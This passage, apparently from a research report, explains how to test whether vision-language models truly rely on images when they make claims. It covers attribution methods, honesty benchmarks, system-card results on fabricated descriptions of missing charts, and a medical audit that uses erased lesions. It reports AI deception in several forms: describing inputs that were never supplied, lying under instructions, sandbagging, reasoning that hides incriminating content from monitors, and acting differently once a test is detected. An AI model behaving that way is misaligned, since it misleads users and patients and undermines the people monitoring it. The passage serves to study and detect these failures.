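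To see where the trouble comes from, suppose the only feature is the banana's hue, and the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 at the hue in the photograph and 0.5 at the reference hue. Completeness requires the score to be the difference, 0.4, whether a slightly greener banana would raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged. The theorems extend this to many features. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, there are models that respond in those two ways and have the same scores, so someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at which way a model responds.

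A score of zero is no safer to interpret, because the model's output may be the same for the photograph and the reference but different for inputs between them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival.

The theorems also cover anything calculated from the scores, including a textual share. They rule out a general guarantee that editing the picture wouldn't change the answer when the visual share is low. They concern the worst case among all models a flexible architecture could represent, so they don't show how often such failures occur with real vision-language models. Bilodeau and colleagues did find failures in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. The theorems also require features with more than a few possible values, so they don't apply directly to a patch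 that is either visible or masked. For such a patch, the Shapley value still averages over many coalitions, and the experimenter may care about only one.

Direct measurements of a total effect avoid the problem. Someone who wants to know how a model responds to a green banana can show it one. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on the relevant alternatives.

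*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions of them, whereas scores for groups can. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are strongly correlated, so this is a reason to treat a whole object as one player.

### The patching illusion

Activation patching changes the model directly, but patching only one direction within an activation can mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, $(a, b)$. The first records the banana's colour, with $a = 1$ for green and $a = -1$ for yellow, but no later layer uses it. The second would push the answer towards "green" if it were positive, but it is zero for both bananas. The component therefore contributes nothing to the answer about colour.

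Now the experimenter runs the model on the yellow banana and patches in the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from the run on the green one. The activations have projections of $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$ on this direction, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1).$$

The patch has used a difference in the unused coordinate to raise the dormant second coordinate from 0 to 1. This moves the answer towards "green", as if the direction carried the colour. Patching the whole activation is a useful check because it would have given $(1, 0)$ and left the answer unchanged.

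Makelov and colleagues found such directions in language models on two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and recalling a fact. The researchers expect these directions to be common in feed-forward layers between two components that communicate the feature. They also found a direction that passed further checks, so they don't reject the method.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their conclusions. The original paper itself shows that the example has another interpretation, in which the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both carry the colour and their effects normally cancel. The patch would then reveal a real cause by separating it from the one that normally cancels it. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel exactly.

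The dispute doesn't affect most of the patching evidence on vision-language models, because those experiments mainly replaced the states of whole tokens, attention heads or layers. It matters more for experiments that take a direction from a probe and change the activation only along that direction. Patching whole components can still miss a real cause, because backup components can take over.

### The tools compared

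| Tool | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost per example | Main failure | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the image | Can the model answer without it? | Answers | 2 runs | A correct guess hides use of the image | Measures the effect of removal directly |
| Swapping the image | Does the answer follow the picture? | Answers | 1 extra run per swap | Confuses misreading with not using the image | Zero for a text-only model, 42 points for an image-only classifier |
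| Hiding or editing a region | Does the relevant part matter? | Answers and an image editor | 1 run per edit, plus a control region | Unclean edits and redundant evidence | Direct if the edit changes nothing else |
| Conflict images | Does the picture or the prior win? | Answers | 1 run, plus making the image | Rates don't carry over to ordinary images | Most errors match the familiar fact |
| MM-SHAP | What share of the contributions belongs to text? | Probabilities | 2p + 1 runs for p players | Depends on players, masking and prompt | Right modality first for 28% (picture task) and 97% (text task) |
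| InterSHAP | How much do image and text add separately and jointly? | Probabilities | 4 coalitions for two inputs | Doesn't locate the evidence | Right modality first for 100% on both tasks |
| CMA | Which edits would change the answer, and in which input? | Probabilities | 45 to 71 seconds | Depends on the edits it finds | Right modality first for 100% on both tasks |
| LPB | Do the inputs pull the answer towards the prior? | Probabilities and internals | 200 to 1,500 runs, or 2 with Seq2SHAP | Penalises correct answers that match the prior | Rankings survive a change of substitute, but signs don't |
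| Activation patching | Which component carries the effect? | Internals | 3 runs, then 1 per further component | Backups, and activations that don't fit together | Direct for the patched component, but depends on the reference input |
| Attention shares | Where does the model attend? | Attention weights | 1 run | Sinks that contribute little | Raw attention beats rollout on deletion curves |
| Probes | Is the information available inside the model? | Internals and labelled examples | 1 run after training | Finds information that the model doesn't use | Accuracy on new examples, which doesn't test use |

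## Honesty tests for claims about images

Honesty here means that a model says what it believes, and accuracy means that its beliefs are true. A model can misread a photograph and still honestly report what it took the photograph to show, or read it correctly and say something else. Comparing a model's answers with the right answers measures accuracy, so an honesty test needs some other way to establish what the model believes.

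### Separating lies from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from accuracy in language models. They give a model a reason to lie, such as instructions to protect a company's reputation, and record what it says. They also ask about the same fact in neutral terms to learn what the model believes. They count a statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, and they score accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

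MASK uses only text, but its design can also be applied to images. Suppose a fruit shop instructs its chatbot to present all stock as ripe. The experimenter shows the chatbot a photograph of green bananas, once with those instructions and once without them.

| Colour given when asked neutrally | Colour given under the shop's instructions | Accurate belief | Honest statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | Yes | Yes |
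| Green | Yellow | Yes | No |
| Yellow | Yellow | No | Yes |
| Yellow | Green | No | No |

An accuracy test would mark the shop's chatbot wrong in both the second and third rows, although only the second contains a lie. It would mark the chatbot right in the fourth row, where the chatbot says something true that it believes is false.

### What "I can see" adds

When a model says "I can see that the banana is yellow," it makes one claim about the banana and another about itself, and either can be false while the other is true.

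A model may answer "yellow" from its language prior while hardly using the photograph. If it gives the same answer no matter how neutrally it is asked, the answer is sincere rather than a lie. It is still ungrounded, and the user would be better off knowing that it is a guess.

A model may write "The scan shows a nodule" when nobody supplied a scan. The patient may well have a nodule, and the question may have given the model reason to expect one, so the claim about the lung can match what the model believes. A MASK-style comparison of that claim with the model's belief would then find nothing wrong, even though the claim that a scan shows the nodule is false. To test that claim, the experimenter could give the model the same input in a separate conversation and ask whether a scan is attached. If the model says no there but describes a scan when asked for a diagnosis, it contradicts its own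 belief. If it claims to have a scan in both conversations, the error is closer to a false memory. The user is misled either way, but training against lying might do little for a model that can't tell that the scan is missing.

A model comes closest to lying about a picture when it denies something it has registered. When models said a three-legged chicken had the usual two legs, probes could often read the true number from their activations. But that doesn't mean the models would ever report that number. The evidence for a lie would be much stronger if a model mentioned the third leg when asked whether anything about the bird was unusual, then said "two" when given a reason to pass the picture off as normal. If it says "two" however the question is worded, MASK's method treats the answer as a sincere mistake.

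### Whether a model has beliefs to contradict

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs, which many people would dispute. A belief is supposed to guide what someone says and does across many situations, whereas a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. A language model can also write in the voice of almost anyone, so its reply to a neutral prompt may be no more its real opinion than a sales pitch it was asked to write.

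The usual reply is that an honesty test needs only a modest notion of belief, namely a stable tendency to give an answer, and to rely on it in other tasks, when nothing in the prompt pushes the model toward a different one. The shop's chatbot has such a tendency if it calls the bananas green however a neutral question is worded, and estimates that they need four more days to ripen. If its answers to neutral questions vary, the experimenter shouldn't attribute a belief to it, and so can't conclude that it lied. This leaves many cases undecided, which seems right.

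A value inside the model that only a probe can read doesn't count as a belief in this modest sense, so probing the model can't replace asking it. Evidence of a belief in this sense also doesn't show whether the model intends to deceive anyone, which most definitions of lying require. An experimenter has to infer intent from the pattern of the model's statements, for example from false statements that appear only when they serve the instructions.

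### Charts that are not there

Developers have mostly run a simpler test of whether a model admits that it lacks an input. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. A classifier labelled 9% of responses from the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking as deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

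OpenAI attributes such failures partly to reinforcement learning, in which a confident answer can wrongly earn a high reward from an imperfect grader. To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, and some required tools that OpenAI had disabled. Others were requests with important content removed. OpenAI gives the example of a question about an image that isn't available.

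The missing-chart test therefore closely resembles part of the training. The table lists it with the other three deception tests from the same comparison. The last row comes from AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer because they are underspecified, rest on a false premise or have no answer. OpenAI reports the share of these questions that each model correctly declined, and the table shows the share it failed to decline.

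| Test | o3 (%) | gpt-5-thinking (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts removed from CharXiv | 87 | 9 | 90 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 | 82 |
| Coding tasks | 47 | 17 | 64 |
| AbstentionBench, failures to decline | 56 | 47 | 16 |

The three large improvements are in the settings that OpenAI trained on. On AbstentionBench, gpt-5-thinking still failed to decline nearly half of the questions it should have declined. The tests also differ in difficulty, so the table can't separate that effect from the effect of similarity to the training. Still, these results are a reason not to treat the 9% as a measure of general candour about evidence. A missing image is also about the easiest gap to detect, because the input contains no image tokens. A model that learns to report a missing image may not learn to admit that a chart is too blurred to read, or that it answered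 without consulting the chart.

OpenAI defines deception as a response that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". Under this definition, how clearly a false answer counts as deceptive depends on the model's reasoning, even when the user receives the same sentence. Suppose the answer begins "The chart shows" when there is no chart. It is clearly deceptive if the reasoning includes a note that the chart is missing and a decision to guess. If the reasoning instead contains a description of an imaginary chart, the answer represents the reasoning faithfully, and only the implied action of looking at a chart is false.

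The same difficulty affects monitoring. OpenAI had another model read the reasoning behind a large set of responses typical of real use. This monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. These rates cover all kinds of deception. For images, such a monitor should do best when the model acknowledges in its reasoning that the picture is missing, and worst when the model makes up the picture's contents there.

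### Why other missing-image rates are so much higher

The 9% rate is far below the average in the mirage study, where models confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time. The two figures come from different models, questions and graders.

The models probably matter most. The mirage rate is an average over systems from several developers, and nothing suggests that all of them had comparable training. OpenAI measured a rate of 87% for o3, well above that average, so its test can produce high rates. o3 and gpt-5-thinking got the same questions, so a lenient classifier or unusually easy questions can't readily explain the difference between them.

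"GPT-5" is also the name of a system rather than a single model. OpenAI describes a router that sends some questions to gpt-5-thinking and others to a faster model, gpt-5-main. OpenAI's comparison on missing charts covers only gpt-5-thinking and o3, so the 9% doesn't apply to answers that chat users may get from gpt-5-main.

The questions also differ. A question about a particular chart often asks for a number or label that is hard to guess. The mirage study's questions were more varied, and the rates rose further when the prompt included an instruction to rely on visual evidence. A prompt that refers to "the attached scan" implies that the scan exists, and a model trained to be helpful may respond as if it does. A missing-image rate therefore describes a model's behavior with a particular style of prompt.

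The graders looked for different things. In the mirage study, a bare "0.5" in answer to a question about an absent chart would count as a mirage, because the answer neither mentions the missing image nor expresses uncertainty. Under OpenAI's definition, the answer would be deceptive only if it misrepresented how the model arrived at the number, which is debatable when the number is the whole answer. "The chart probably shows 0.5" might not be counted as a mirage because it expresses uncertainty, although it still implies that there is a chart.

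Running one model on both sets of questions, with both graders, would show how much each difference contributes.

### Absent attachments and newer system cards

Anthropic tests for what it calls input hallucinations, in which a model invents something the user never supplied. Some prompts request a tool the model doesn't have, and others refer to missing context, such as an attachment that isn't there. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model handled missing context correctly in 93.8% of cases. The rate for the best earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, was 80.8%, so failures fell by about two thirds.

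Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% on missing context, slightly below Mythos Preview, but scored 89.5% on unavailable tools, above Mythos Preview's 84.8%. A model that discloses one kind of missing input more reliably therefore doesn't necessarily do so for another. A missing attachment can be a spreadsheet or a photograph, so none of these scores covers missing images alone, and comparing them with OpenAI's 9% would be a mistake. Both models date from spring 2026 and have since had several successors.

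*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview also scored 95.4% for honesty on MASK. That is close to its score on missing context, but the two tests detect different failures. A model could stick to its beliefs under any kind of pressure and still wrongly believe that it had received an attachment.

More recent tests at OpenAI concentrate on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether the model deceives users. One measures how often it makes false reports about coding work, including false claims to have checked something. The other gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and records whether the model acknowledges this in its final message. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed four times as often as Astra on coding and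 ten times as often on search. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour, and it chose the coding tasks to provoke it, so the rates don't estimate how often users are misled. The card's vision section covers a separate problem, whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images.

OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If this is also true when an input is missing, comparing the reasoning with the answer will catch fewer cases where the model describes a chart it wasn't given, and testers will have to rely more on how the model behaves when they remove the chart.

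Most of these tests deliberately withhold an input. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a problem arises in ordinary use. The company took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and automatically labelled the replies, including for several kinds of deception. Such a sample would include failed uploads about as often as they occur in practice, but they may be so rare that even a large sample contains few of them.

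### Unanswerable questions and deliberate deception

*MoHoBench* (2025) keeps the image and makes the question unanswerable. Its more than 12,000 questions are of four types: those that need context from outside the picture, have a false premise, are subjective or philosophical, or are too vague. The benchmark treats a model as honest if it declines to answer and doesn't make something up. Most of the 28 models tested often failed to decline when they should have.

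Declining is an imperfect sign of honesty, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect refusal rate on a set with no answerable ones. The four types of question also differ in what they reveal about image use. "What was this woman thinking about ten years ago?" is unanswerable whatever the photograph shows, so a model can decline it from the wording alone. "What colour is the dog's collar?", asked about a picture with no dog, requires the model to notice that the dog is absent. Repeating the question with a picture of a dog wearing a collar would show whether the refusal depended on the image. MoHoBench concludes that visual information strongly affects honesty, so training on text alone is unlikely to be enough.

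These failures can be simple mistakes, as when a model doesn't notice that there is no dog in the picture. *Debate with Images* (2025) is about deliberate deception. Its benchmark, MM-DeceptionBench, covers six categories: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sandbagging (hiding an ability), bluffing, obfuscation, deliberate omission and fabrication. The scenarios give the model some reason to mislead the user about a picture, much as MASK does with text.

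Detecting this automatically is difficult because a monitor has to judge both the picture and the motive. The researchers had several models debate whether a response was deceptive, using visual evidence to support their arguments. With GPT-4o, this multiplied Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with human judgements beyond chance, by 1.5 and accuracy by 1.25. The ratio alone doesn't show how reliable the monitor became, since kappa could have risen from 0.2 to 0.3 or from 0.5 to 0.75. The human judgements are also limited, because people can see that a response conflicts with a picture and suits the model's instructions, but not whether the model registered the detail it left out.

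### When the image is present

Suppose a program checks whether its input contains image tokens. If not, it replies that no image is attached. If so, it ignores them, answers from the language prior and begins with "I can see". This program would have a deception rate of zero on the missing charts. It would also pass a MASK-style test, as long as it gave the same answers with and without pressure, and it could decline many of MoHoBench's questions from their wording. Replacing the image with a different one would reveal the problem, because the program's answer would stay the same.

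No real model is likely to be this extreme, but small failures with images present could still outnumber the ones that missing-image tests detect. Suppose a model receives 100,000 questions about pictures, and 100 of them arrive without the picture. If it invents an image 9% of the time, it does so in 9 of those 100 cases. If 1% of its answers to the other 99,900 questions claim to see something that the picture did nothing to support, there are 999 such answers.

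A model's claims about what it did are easier to check in tests with broken tools than in tests with images. If a model writes that it searched the web, a grader can check the log to see whether it ran a search. For an attached photograph, the log can confirm only that the model received it, so an experimenter has to measure whether the photograph affected the answer.

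## Building a grounding audit into an honesty evaluation

A model can pass every missing-image test and still make claims about a picture without relying on it. To check whether a claim relies on the picture, an evaluator can edit the picture to make the claim false and see whether the model still makes it. Suppose a model describes a photograph of a kitchen table by saying, "I can see a yellow banana in a blue bowl. There appears to be a spoon beside it. The banana is probably sweet."

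### Choosing the claims

The evaluator first splits the description into single claims, which a language model can do automatically. *IntroConformal* (2026) prompts the model for short sentences that each state one fact and make sense on their own. It excludes judgements that nobody could verify from the image and has the model delete hedges such as "appears to". An honesty audit should keep the hedges, because they show the user that the model being evaluated is unsure.

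The evaluator then marks the claims that the model presents as seen. In this example, these include the colour of the banana, the colour of the bowl and the presence of the spoon. The claim about sweetness doesn't count, because the model marks it as an inference with "probably". "The banana is yellow" should count even without "I can see", because the user asked for a description of the photograph.

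### Making each claim false

For each claim, an image editor alters the picture so that the claim is false and everything else stays the same. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes an automatic way to choose such edits for multiple-choice questions. Each edit may change only one object or attribute, must make the original answer clearly false and another option clearly true, and must not depend on details too small to see. Editing succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts and cost about 643 yuan, or roughly 2 US cents per successful picture.

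The evaluator also has to check the edits. *EviSafe* (2026) warns that generated pictures can contain artefacts and that edits to whole scenes are less reliable than edits to objects or writing. Software can do much of the checking. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, the automatic check agreed with one human annotator on 90% of 128 edits and with another on 95%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 87%.

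Each claim also needs a control picture, in which the same tool changes a similar area elsewhere and leaves the claim true. The evaluator repeats the original request with every picture and calculates

$$G = \Pr(\text{claim repeated} \mid \text{control edit}) - \Pr(\text{claim repeated} \mid \text{claim made false}).$$

A model that always repeats the claim has a gap $G$ of zero, and so does one that drops the claim whenever a picture looks edited. The table gives made-up results for 20 descriptions of each picture.

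| Claim | Edit that makes it false | Repeated, original | Repeated, control edit | Repeated, claim made false | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The banana is yellow | Banana recoloured green | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0.25 |
| The bowl is blue | Bowl recoloured red | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| There is a spoon beside the bowl | Spoon removed | 18 | 17 | 8 | 0.45 |

The model's claim about the bowl changes with the bowl's actual colour. But the model calls a green banana yellow in 15 of 20 descriptions, so its "I can see" is unreliable for the banana's colour. Its claim about the spoon falls between these two, perhaps because a bowl makes a spoon likely.

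The evaluator should repeat the original request instead of asking "What colour is the banana?" A direct question draws attention to the banana, so the model might then read its colour from the image even if it had guessed the colour in its description.

### Finding out why a claim persists

The wording of the request is the easiest cause to rule out. Zhou and colleagues found that when they asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B how many legs an animal had, it kept its original answer for 131 of 138 altered pictures. When they told it to count the legs, it still kept its original answer for 120 of 132.

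Someone with access to the model's activations can also train a probe to read the banana's colour. Zhou and colleagues compare how far an edit moves the probe's reading towards the new fact with how far it moves the model's output. If the reading changes from yellow to green but the output barely changes, the new colour was available to the model but had little influence on the output. If neither changes, the model may not have registered the new colour, though the probe could also have missed it. Activation patching can then show where in the network the edit's influence fades.

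Investigating the cause inside the model is the only step that requires its weights, so an outsider needs an open-weight model or the developer's help for it. An outsider can do the rest of the audit through an interface that accepts pictures and returns text.

The example takes 20 runs for the original picture and 40 for each claim, or 140 in total. Even so, the banana's gap of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.10. An evaluator who wants to compare models should therefore test many claims with three runs each instead of a few claims with many runs each.

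### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are ungrounded, and that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. It flags 80 + 180 = 260 claims, of which only 31% are ungrounded. If just 10 of the 1,000 claims were ungrounded, a detector with the same detection rates would flag 206 claims, of which only 8 (4%) would be ungrounded.

Such a detector is still useful for choosing cases to review, because nearly one in three flagged claims is ungrounded, compared with one in ten claims picked at random. It can also help compare models. If 10% of a model's claims were ungrounded, the detector would flag 26% of all its claims. If 20% were ungrounded, it would flag 32%. A thousand independent claims from each model would be enough to detect this difference, provided the detector's error rates are the same for both.

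A grounding detector may not be equally accurate for every model. CLEAR, the phrase-by-phrase method in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, had an AUROC of 80% for MedGemma and 68% for a Qwen model on the same chest X-ray dataset. An evaluator would have to measure the detector's errors separately for each model, using claims whose grounding is known.

More than two thirds of the flagged claims in the example are grounded, so a flag alone is not enough evidence that the model guessed a particular answer. Even if the model did guess, that wouldn't prove it lied, because it may believe its guess.

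Actual detectors tend to be worse than the one in the example. If the scores of grounded and ungrounded claims follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of ungrounded claims with 20% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of 88%. CLEAR's AUROC on ordinary reports and answers ranged from 68 to 80%. At the same false alarm rate, it would catch 43 to 63 of the 100 ungrounded claims, and 19 to 26% of the claims it flagged would be ungrounded. Even these figures are generous, because language models labeled each phrase by comparing it with a reference answer, so correct guesses counted as grounded, as they did with VIB-Probe.

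Published precision figures can also mislead if ungrounded claims are rarer in practice than in the test. With MedGemma on one set of questions about X-rays, CLEAR's average precision was 93%. But a method with an AUROC of 47%, slightly worse than chance, had an average precision of 78% on the same data. This implies that most phrases in the sample counted as hallucinated.

A second detector with the same error rates would leave 100 of the 260 flags, 64 of them correct. This assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, which they probably don't, because several tools can wrongly flag the same claim as ungrounded when both the picture and the prior support it.

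Reviewers can also look for answers that rely on an input to an unusual degree. In the planted-shortcut tests of Hasić and colleagues, one threshold flagged every case in which a classifier followed a mark in the image, 74% of those in which it followed a planted line of text, and none of the cases without a shortcut. But the shortcuts were rare in these tests, and the method may miss guesses by a model that guesses routinely, because they will look normal.

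### An audit of nine medical models

The closest existing audit is *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026). They used software to fill in the lesion with plausible surroundings in 219 public images from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. For the control, they used the same software to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere. They then asked nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same question about each version, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" Their main measure is the gap $G$, except that they also count a referral to a clinician as dropping the claim.

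The models answered 83 to 89% of the questions correctly when the lesion was present, but reported a finding in 41 to 62% of the images where it had been erased. Models whose accuracy differed by less than 6 percentage points differed by about 20 points in how often they reported an erased lesion. For three of the models, the problem persisted with a cautionary prompt, with solved examples and at the highest reasoning setting.

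A test that removed the whole image would have missed this. When Gurram and colleagues supplied a plain grey image, all nine models responded with a request for a better one and none reported a finding. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's responses with and without the image as a sign of grounding. These nine models would look well grounded by that test, although they reported 42 to 57% of the erased lesions in the same cases. Their claims apparently depended on having an image of the right kind, but often not on the lesion being in it.

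Editing doesn't always remove all signs of a lesion, however. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images were edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. The nine models reported the finding 43% of the time on the 20 images that the specialists accepted as free of it. This is good evidence that the claims often don't depend on the lesion, but it rests on few images and one specialist per image type. The 43% also isn't an error rate for ordinary practice, since the models reported a finding 9 to 31% of the time on unedited images without a lesion.

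Some questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, and "yes" may be right if another abnormality remains after the erasure. In colonoscopy, the models reported 52% of erased polyps when asked such general questions and 27% when asked specifically about a polyp. An auditor should therefore test claims that name what the model says it saw.

### Objections and replies

The audit tests only claims that the model presents as seen, because models should answer some questions from text and prior knowledge. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour associated with stop signs, which a model should answer without consulting the picture. The audit also sets no limit on text's share of the contributions, so a model can rely heavily on the question and still have a gap of 1. Prior knowledge is also a sensible guide when a picture is unclear, so the edit should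 be obvious to people and reasonably common in life, such as making a banana green rather than blue.

Overdetermined claims may look ungrounded. Recolouring the banana instead of hiding it reduces this problem, but if the model still says "yellow", that doesn't prove it ignored the original colour. The auditor should report that the model would often have made the claim even if it were false, not that the model ignored the image. This matters more to a user, because "I can see" is of little value if the model would have written the same about a green banana.

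A model may also recognise an edited picture as a test. Gurram and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished control edits from unedited images with an AUROC of 83%, so the edits leave detectable traces. The control edit protects against a model that denies every finding in an edited picture, but not against one that relies more on the image when it detects editing. Such a model could have a perfect gap in the audit and return to guessing afterwards. The remedy is to include pairs of real photographs, such as the same bowl with a yellow banana and with a green one.

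Gurram and colleagues used real pairs of images to test how training on the audit's own kind of edits affects a model. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, on erased, control-edited and ordinary images to produce MedScope-4B. The last column of the table gives the gap on the 103 real pairs, each made up of one unedited frame with a polyp and one without, from the same colonoscopy videos.

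| Model | Correct when lesion present (%) | Reported after erasure (%) | Gap, edited images | Gap, unedited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3 | 53.9 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8 | 42.0 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9 | 9.6 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| MedScope-4B-N (also trained on unedited images) | 84.7 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

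Training more than doubled the gap on edited images but left it unchanged on unedited pairs. Judged by edited images alone, MedScope-4B would seem far better grounded than any commercial model. In two further tests, it also answered "absent" for all 148 X-rays of collapsed lungs, probably because its training included very few such X-rays. Adding unedited images to the training raised the gap on unedited pairs, so training can improve real performance, but the auditor needs images unlike the training data to tell whether it has improved.

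The same problem arises with other scores. A training method by Zafar and colleagues penalises answers that stay the same when the image changes. A model could avoid this penalty by changing its answer whenever the image changes, even when the right answer is the same, so an auditor would have to include image swaps that leave the right answer unchanged. Training on LPB lowered one model's score without raising its accuracy. Developers should therefore keep some subjects, editing tools and real pairs out of training.

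Developers also have a reason to repeat the audit after ordinary training. Cohere Labs Community reports that reinforcement learning on medical questions with images gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the highest accuracy of the three versions tested, 58.8%, but the share of its answers that changed when the image was swapped fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. Some of this fall could have occurred because the model got better at reading pairs of images that share a correct answer, but a developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't know to check.

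### What US regulators require

Models that write about medical images are moving towards clinical use. In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave breakthrough designation to Cognita CXR, a vision-language model for chest X-rays (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for software that drafts radiology reports. The designation speeds up development and review, but it isn't permission to sell the product.

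Software that analyses medical images directly remains a regulated device, according to an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. In April the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology software from review before sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns as variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The agency said review was necessary to ensure safety and effectiveness, which are both different from grounding.

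In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It asks for comments on how to assess risk, evaluate devices before sale and monitor them afterwards, and creates no new requirements. It raises the idea of a voluntary file in which the developer of a general-purpose model could give the agency confidential information about the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that companies that build devices on the model would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective.

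*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by the consultancy Innolitics, lists three options for monitoring: repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples, and watching for drift. Clinicians can tell whether a report fits a scan, but not whether the model arrived at a correct statement by guessing. A repeated benchmark could reveal a loss of grounding if it included matched pairs. If it used only unaltered images, it would miss any loss that left accuracy unchanged.

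### Which tools are ready

Matched pictures with a control are ready for comparing models on specific claims about objects, attributes and findings. They are less proven for free descriptions, where a model may not mention the fact being tested. When Gurram and colleagues made an open-ended request, MedScope-4B named the finding in 47% of 36 original images and in none of the erased ones. Its gap was only 0.47, and the test did not show that the model was better than the commercial ones.

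The table gives the number of model runs for one claim, not counting repetitions. "Support" means that a tool can help choose cases or explain a result but shouldn't be used to decide whether a claim is grounded.

| Tool | Access | Runs per claim | Judgement for auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched edit or real pair, with a control | Answers | 3 | Ready for comparing models |
| Missing image | Answers | 1, shared by all claims in an answer | Ready, but only for testing whether a model notices the absence |
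| Disrupting the region behind a phrase (CLEAR) | Answers, plus a model that locates the region | At least 2 | Support: choosing phrases for review |
| The model's own explanation | Answers | 1 extra | Support: choosing what to edit |
| Two-player scores (InterSHAP, CMA) | Answer probabilities | 4, plus a search of 45 to 71 seconds for CMA | Support: finding unusual reliance |
| Textual share (MM-SHAP) | Answer probabilities | 81 for 40 players | Unproven |
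| LPB | Probabilities and internals | 200 to 1,500, or 2 with a trained explainer | Support on conflict images, unproven on ordinary ones |
| Activation patching | Internals | 2, plus 1 per component | Support: tracing why a claim persists |
| Probes | Internals | 1 per picture after training | Support: testing whether the fact was available |
| Attention maps | Internals | 1 | Support for locating evidence, unproven as a measure of use |
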